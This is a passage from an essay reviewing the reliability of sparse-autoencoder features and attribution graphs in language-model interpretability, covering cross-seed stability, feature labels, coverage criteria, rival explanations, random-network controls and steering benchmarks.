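In his study of attribution graphs, Li also tested whether link weights carry over from one seed to another. He wrote each feature vector of SAE $A$ as a combination of a few vectors from SAE $B$. If the decoder directions satisfy $D_A = D_B M$ and the encoder rows satisfy $E_A = N E_B$, then the tables of link weights satisfy

$$W_A = E_A\,J\,D_A = N\,(E_B\,J\,D_B)\,M = N\,W_B\,M$$

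where $J$ is the Jacobian between the two layers. An exact pair of conversion tables $M$ and $N$ would therefore reproduce one seed's graph from the other's without matching any features one to one.

The tables were only approximate for the SAEs that Li trained on Pythia-70M. When $B$'s graph included all of $B$'s features, the converted graph recovered 0.85 of the squared norm (the sum of the squared link weights) for links between the features active in $A$. This fell to 0.47 when $B$'s graph included only its active features, as an ordinary attribution graph does.

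Most of the loss involved features just below the TopK cutoff (see the section on attribution graphs). Restoring the tenth of $B$'s inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The underlying connections are therefore more reproducible than the graphs researchers usually draw, because a small difference in encoder score can determine whether a feature appears in a graph.

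Combining features also worked much better than matching them one to one. Over the whole graph, including inactive features, combinations recovered 0.57 of the squared norm and one-to-one matching only 0.22. This is consistent with the poor results for groups in the vision models, because the conversion tables only have to reproduce directions and encoder rows, while a replacement in an ablation also has to be active on the right inputs at the right strength.

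### Training steadier dictionaries

A different training method might make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. But when they continued training a pool of stable features, some became less stable, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

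*C²R* (2026) adds a training term that rewards consistency across samples, to reduce splitting and absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, its decoder directions overlapped less than those of two standard types of SAE. With less overlap, several features should share one score less often, but two dictionaries with little internal overlap could still differ from each other.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises features that it can easily rebuild from shared parts. If $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction $d_i$, the penalty for that feature is

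$$p_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. In GPT-2 Large, this separated one feature for "too" into the sense of "excessively" and the sense of "also". Across the dictionary, the average correlation between features' activity fell by 7.5% and a score for the quality of their descriptions rose by 7.6%, while the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The improvement was uneven, with only 51.6% of matched features getting better description scores. It also concerns how clean the features are, so it doesn't show that another seed would produce the same ones.

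### Are there atomic features after all?

Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries can differ even if the model has a fixed list of atomic features, because each dictionary recovers only part of the list. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few atomic features. Under further conditions on the data and the sparsity setting, they prove that a dictionary of size $m$ recovers atomic feature $i$ whenever

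$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, the features are ordered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller sum on the right, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones. A similar theorem for general and specific features predicts that a general feature lost to splitting or absorption will eventually return.

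These predictions were tested on two embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries matched a feature with a similar direction in every larger dictionary. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The overlap was at most 15% with principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, so similar data alone probably doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs. The feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so at least some feature splitting seems to come from allowing too few active features.

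This is the best evidence so far that larger dictionaries don't simply keep splitting features indefinitely. It is less direct evidence about attribution graphs, because the test used vectors for whole texts instead of a language model's activations at each token. Nearly a third of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries also did not persist.

Even a fixed list of atomic features wouldn't always make scores unique. Suppose a specific feature $c$ is active only when a general feature $g$ is. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

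$$f_g\,d_g+f_c\,d_c=(f_g+\lambda f_c)\,d_g+f_c\,(d_c-\lambda d_g)$$

Both sides add the same vector, and the same features are active on the same inputs. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the two descriptions as equivalent, but their attribution scores can differ. For example, if both activations are 1 and the gradients along $d_g$ and $d_c$ are 0.4 and 0.8, then with $\lambda = 0$ the general feature scores 0.4 and the specific one 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are swapped. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep only the specific feature in the first graph and only the general feature in the second, although the scores total 1.2 in both.

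### Matching whole dictionaries

One-to-one matching can't represent a feature that has split. If a feature splits into three that each carry a third of its squared activation, each has a co-activation of only 0.58 with the original. At a threshold of 0.7, the original would appear to have no counterpart.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead match whole dictionaries by optimal transport. Each feature gets a weight proportional to its average squared activation, and the weights in each dictionary add up to 1. A plan $P$ then moves the weight from one dictionary to the other at the lowest total cost:

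$$\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\;2\big(1-s_{\text{act}}(i,j)\big)$$

In practice, a small penalty spreads the weight over more partners. For the split feature, the plan sends a third of the weight to each part. In the "lion" example, the L and lion features have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 without absorption, and 0.6 and 0.4 with it. The plan moves 0.6 from the old L feature to the new one and 0.2 to the new lion feature. That 0.2 is a quarter of the old L feature's weight, which matches the quarter of words on which the L feature stopped activating.

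Matches between features can be lopsided in real dictionaries. In a very small language model, Suvorikova and colleagues found two features from different seeds that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan moved 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. Treating them as the same feature would hide the second one's broader activity.

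Transport shows where two dictionaries differ, but the fractions depend on the text and on the chosen similarity measure. Suvorikova and colleagues note that the fractions don't establish that two features have the same effect on the output. Researchers still have to compare ablations to test that.

### Using neurons instead

A model's neurons don't depend on a dictionary's size or seed, and they leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection to using neurons is that a graph needs too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges that objection on the same subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used to show the advantage of SAE features.

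The paper built circuits from the activations of individual neurons inside each MLP instead of the numbers in the MLP's output vector, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. It then chose the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of that preference. The circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features for the same MLPs.

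Sparsity is therefore a weak reason to prefer SAE features, at least on these simple tasks. Ease of interpretation may be a better reason, since Patel and colleagues could group a much larger share of transcoder features than of neurons. Neurons are fixed only within one trained model, and they would probably differ too if developers retrained the model from a different seed.

### What an explanation must keep

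The number of features in a graph, their individual scores and their labels can all change while the model stays the same, so an explanation of the model should not depend on them. In the Dallas example, a larger dictionary might split the Texas feature into several or move part of its role into a feature for Dallas. If the two-step account is right, researchers should still find a group of features that carries the information about Texas, and replacing it with the corresponding California group should still change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

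Other studies found the same intermediate step with transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B and with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so the step was probably not an artifact of one dictionary. But these studies changed the model as well as the units, so they don't show how much one model's graph would vary between dictionaries.

A more controlled test would keep the model and prompts fixed. Researchers would train a second dictionary, group its features without consulting the first set of groups, and repeat the same interventions. They should compare the effects of whole groups, because many features will have no individual match in the other dictionary. If the results differ, the grouping could be poor, or the second dictionary could have left the relevant information in its reconstruction error.

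Comparing the vectors that the two groups add is a useful first check and takes little computation, but it can't replace the interventions. In Li's vision experiments, one matched pair had a squared difference of 0.178 at its own layer, within the limit of 0.25. The pair failed at the model's output, where the difference was 0.451, and failed again on a new set of images.

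## What it takes to explain a behaviour

Researchers who score and group features usually want to explain why a model behaves as it does. They rarely write the argument out in full, but it has five premises:

1. The features mean what their labels say.
2. The scores track the features' real effects.
3. The listed features account for most of the behaviour.
4. No rival account fits equally well.
5. The account holds on new inputs.

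The conclusion is that the model behaves this way because of these features.

### Labels

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked the labels that a language model had written for features in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it on an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, Llama stopped writing "coffin" and used words such as "casket" instead.

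An attribution score for "coffin" could be accurate in this case, since the feature does make the word more likely. But anyone who relied on the feature's label would wrongly conclude that the prediction was related to coffee.

Another layer had five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the feature about wine and coffee and "WiFi" for the one about cafés. They then rescaled the activations to make them comparable and measured how strongly each feature responded to each list. If the labels described the features well, each list should activate its own feature most.

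| Words chosen for | Response of that feature | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (same feature) |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (same feature) |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

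Only two of the five lists did so, and guessing would get about one right. The test is a little unfair to the drinks feature, which is active mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank" (including "cup of poison") and so had little chance of responding to "Pinot Noir" by itself. The five features may well do different things, but their labels don't show how they differ.

Other features, including those for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have", were active on text that matched their labels and had the expected effects when the researchers steered with them. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are.

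Automatic labels are usually defended as provisional. Ronge and colleagues point out that Anthropic researchers have suggested treating them as hypotheses, and a researcher who finds a wrong label can rewrite it and keep the feature. This defence is reasonable if someone checks the labels that an explanation relies on. A good average score across a dictionary's labels does not replace that check. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that the features contributing most to total activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%, but an average that counts every feature equally gives these ten almost no weight.

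Another weakness of labels is that we can't tell from the texts that activate a feature which relevant texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model read 15 texts that activated a feature and write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

The researchers tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. The new texts don't seem to be the cause. People who compared 62 of the failures with a feature's real examples judged 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for other real examples. The 6% may not apply to the whole dictionary, because the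 researchers had already excluded about four fifths of their sample, features that were either too rare to test or often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples.

### Coverage

Attribution scores match real effects well when researchers ablate one feature at a time, but less well when they steer strongly or when features can compensate for one another. Even if the scores are perfect, the listed features might account for only a small part of the behaviour.

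Researchers use three criteria to judge whether a set of features explains a behaviour. Let $N$ be the full model, $C$ the proposed set of features, and $m(S)$ the target output when only the parts in $S$ are on.

- The set is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour by itself: $m(C)\approx m(N)$.
- It is complete if the behaviour disappears without it: $m(N\setminus C)\approx m(\varnothing)$. (The completeness axiom for attribution scores is a different condition.)
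- It is minimal if dropping any member $i$ does damage: $m(C\setminus\{i\})$ is clearly below $m(C)$.

Sometimes no set of features is faithful, complete and minimal. In the earlier redundancy example, $y=\min(h_1+h_2,1)$ with both activations at 1, the set containing only $h_1$ is faithful and minimal but not complete, because $h_2$ still produces the full output when $h_1$ is removed. The set with both features is faithful and complete but not minimal, since either one can be removed without changing the output. A looser version of minimality keeps a feature if removing it changes the output once some of the others are removed, and both features meet this condition.

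How faithful a circuit appears also depends on the measure used. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers. Suppose the model prefers "Austin" to the alternative by 4 logits and the circuit prefers it by 0.4. Both give the same answer, so this input adds nothing to the circuit error. But if the empty circuit has no preference, the circuit reproduces only a tenth of the logit difference.

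A list of features cannot account for anything in the dictionary's reconstruction error. Suppose the activation vector is (10, 1) and the target output is its second number. A dictionary that reconstructs the vector as (10, 0) captures 99% of its squared length but none of the output, so the error, (0, 1), gets the entire attribution score.

Error nodes, like those in the graphs by Marks and colleagues, raise a graph's faithfulness but explain nothing because they have no labels. Reporting faithfulness with and without them would show how much the features contribute.

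A partial account can still be correct. The paths in a graph with low faithfulness may be among several that the model uses. In that case, researchers can claim only that these features contribute to the behaviour, not that the model behaves this way because of them.

### Rival accounts

Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

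The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else deleted, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network.

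As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Méloux and colleagues treat two accounts as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some of the rival accounts may differ only slightly. XOR also has just four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases where the accounts could differ. Still, a language model has far more possible circuits, and a dictionary trained from another random seed can produce another account of the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues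 reply that if the problem disappears in larger models, someone needs to show why.

Rival explanations can pass the same test and still lead to different predictions about the model. In the redundancy example, "$h_1$ produces the output" and "$h_2$ produces the output" both pass a test that runs each feature by itself. On either account, ablating the one feature it names should remove the output, but it doesn't. Some philosophers and researchers would say that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it lets us predict and control the model, but this works only while the rivals make the same predictions.

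More varied interventions can eliminate some rival explanations. For example, swapping in the California features ruled out the idea that Claude 3.5 Haiku had only memorised "Austin". Preferring the simplest explanation is less reliable, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report every remaining explanation instead of picking one.

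### Structure in random networks

That paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for them, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise an image classifier's weights. SAEs find features that look interpretable in untrained transformers. In the paper's own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive or negative, although the model had learned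 nothing.

A random network still gives each word its own vector, so it preserves structure that is already in the text. A probe can therefore detect a word like "awful", and an SAE can learn a feature for "coffee".

The obvious control is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network does better than each of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 0.05. For large models, researchers can use controls that need less compute, such as randomising a single block or shuffling the labels.

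Interpretability scores and clusters need this control most, because a random network can produce both. A random network seems less likely to produce the Dallas result, since an untrained model doesn't answer "Austin". But interventions can still mislead. The paper cites work in which causal methods also found explanations in random networks, and a search over enough combinations of neurons may eventually find some that fit. Interventions are more convincing when researchers choose the features before running the test.

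### One answer or a general tendency

It is easier to explain why a model gave one answer than why it tends to behave in a certain way. An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt can explain why the model wrote "Austin", but a claim about how models recall capitals needs evidence from many prompts, such as the 100 that Patel and colleagues tested.

Feature sensitivity matters much more for general claims. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it is active on all such requests, studying it can show how the model handles them in general. If it is active on only 40% of them, and ablating it stops the model from refusing those, the feature explains those refusals well, but it plays no part in how the model refuses the other 60%.

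Larger dictionaries may make this worse. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested. Clustering could help if other features in the same group are active on the cases one feature misses, but researchers would have to check that those features have the same effect.

A narrow set of prompts can also mislead in the opposite way. One feature that Ronge and colleagues studied is active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A researcher who looked only at text about coffee might mistake it for a feature about Africa.

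Finding the same feature in separate studies is some evidence of a general cause. OpenAI's "provocative" feature, for example, ranked first in two studies. A more direct test would be to choose the features and predict the effects of ablating them, then ablate them on paraphrased prompts and on prompts about other subjects. The test should also include prompts on which the behaviour doesn't occur. If the features are just as active on those prompts, something else must determine whether the behaviour occurs.

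### Are interpretable features more useful?

If interpretable features are the right units for explaining a model, we might expect them to be good for controlling it too. Wang and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity in each of three models. They scored each SAE on steering and on interpretability, which they measured by how well a language model could use descriptions of the SAE's features to predict when those features were active.

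The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298 (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, this means that if you picked two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one would also be better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was stronger for sparse SAEs. It was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative with 520 or more, though each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs.

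Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation vanishes once they select the features that steer best. They base this on a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selecting features. An SAE that already steers well has less room to gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tested each method on detecting which passages contained a concept, steering answers towards the concept, or both. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

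| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation on passages that contain the concept and subtracts the average on passages that don't. It beat the SAE features on both tasks.

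The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing a feature by how well it separated labelled examples, instead of by its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a much better feature than the one labelled with the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that automatic labels partly explain the SAEs' poor results. But better selection didn't improve steering, and the improved detection score only matched the score from counting words.

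Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve the labels by matching SAE features to the tags users had given posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. Steering with the labelled features worked about as well as LoRA on several forums, though still not as well as prompting. Removing a filter that kept only features with strong effects on the output made little difference, so features whose activity matched a tag usually had the matching effect on the output too.

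This is encouraging for labels based on data, but the results are not directly comparable with those in *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches after filtering. The tags were also simpler than the original labels, and prompting also did better with these simpler tags.

The fact that prompting outperforms SAEs is not a serious objection to using SAEs as a source of explanations, because developers train models to follow instructions, and a prompt that works doesn't show what happened inside the model. The detection results are more worrying. If averaging a few dozen examples picks out a concept better than the feature named after it, there is little reason to think the feature is the unit the model itself uses to represent that concept.

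### Scores and clusters as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers would say that all this asks too much of scores and clusters, which are only meant to suggest hypotheses for later experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands for this reason. *AxBench* doesn't test how well methods suggest hypotheses, because it supplies every concept in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods need someone to name the concept first. Those methods would not have revealed the unexpected measurement-error group that Bhalla and colleagues found.

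I think this defence largely succeeds, but it gives up the original conclusion.

If the scores only suggest that certain features cause a behaviour, the evidence that they do has to come from the experiments. The researchers chose those features because they had high scores and sensible labels, so the scores and labels can't count again as support.

The number of hypotheses tested also matters. Suppose a researcher tests 20 groups of features that have no real effect, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The chance that at least one group passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the researcher reported only that group, the result would look as convincing as a correct result from testing a single group. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many groups they tried and repeating the successful test on new prompts.

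A method for finding hypotheses should also find better ones than the alternatives do. Random features are an easy baseline. Two harder ones are equally influential features without labels, as in Birardi and Paulo's experiments, and a simple difference in means when the concept is known.

Even a good shortlist can leave out the real cause, because it can't include features the dictionary never learned or anything in the reconstruction error. So if researchers search a model's features for signs of dangerous behaviour and find none, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.
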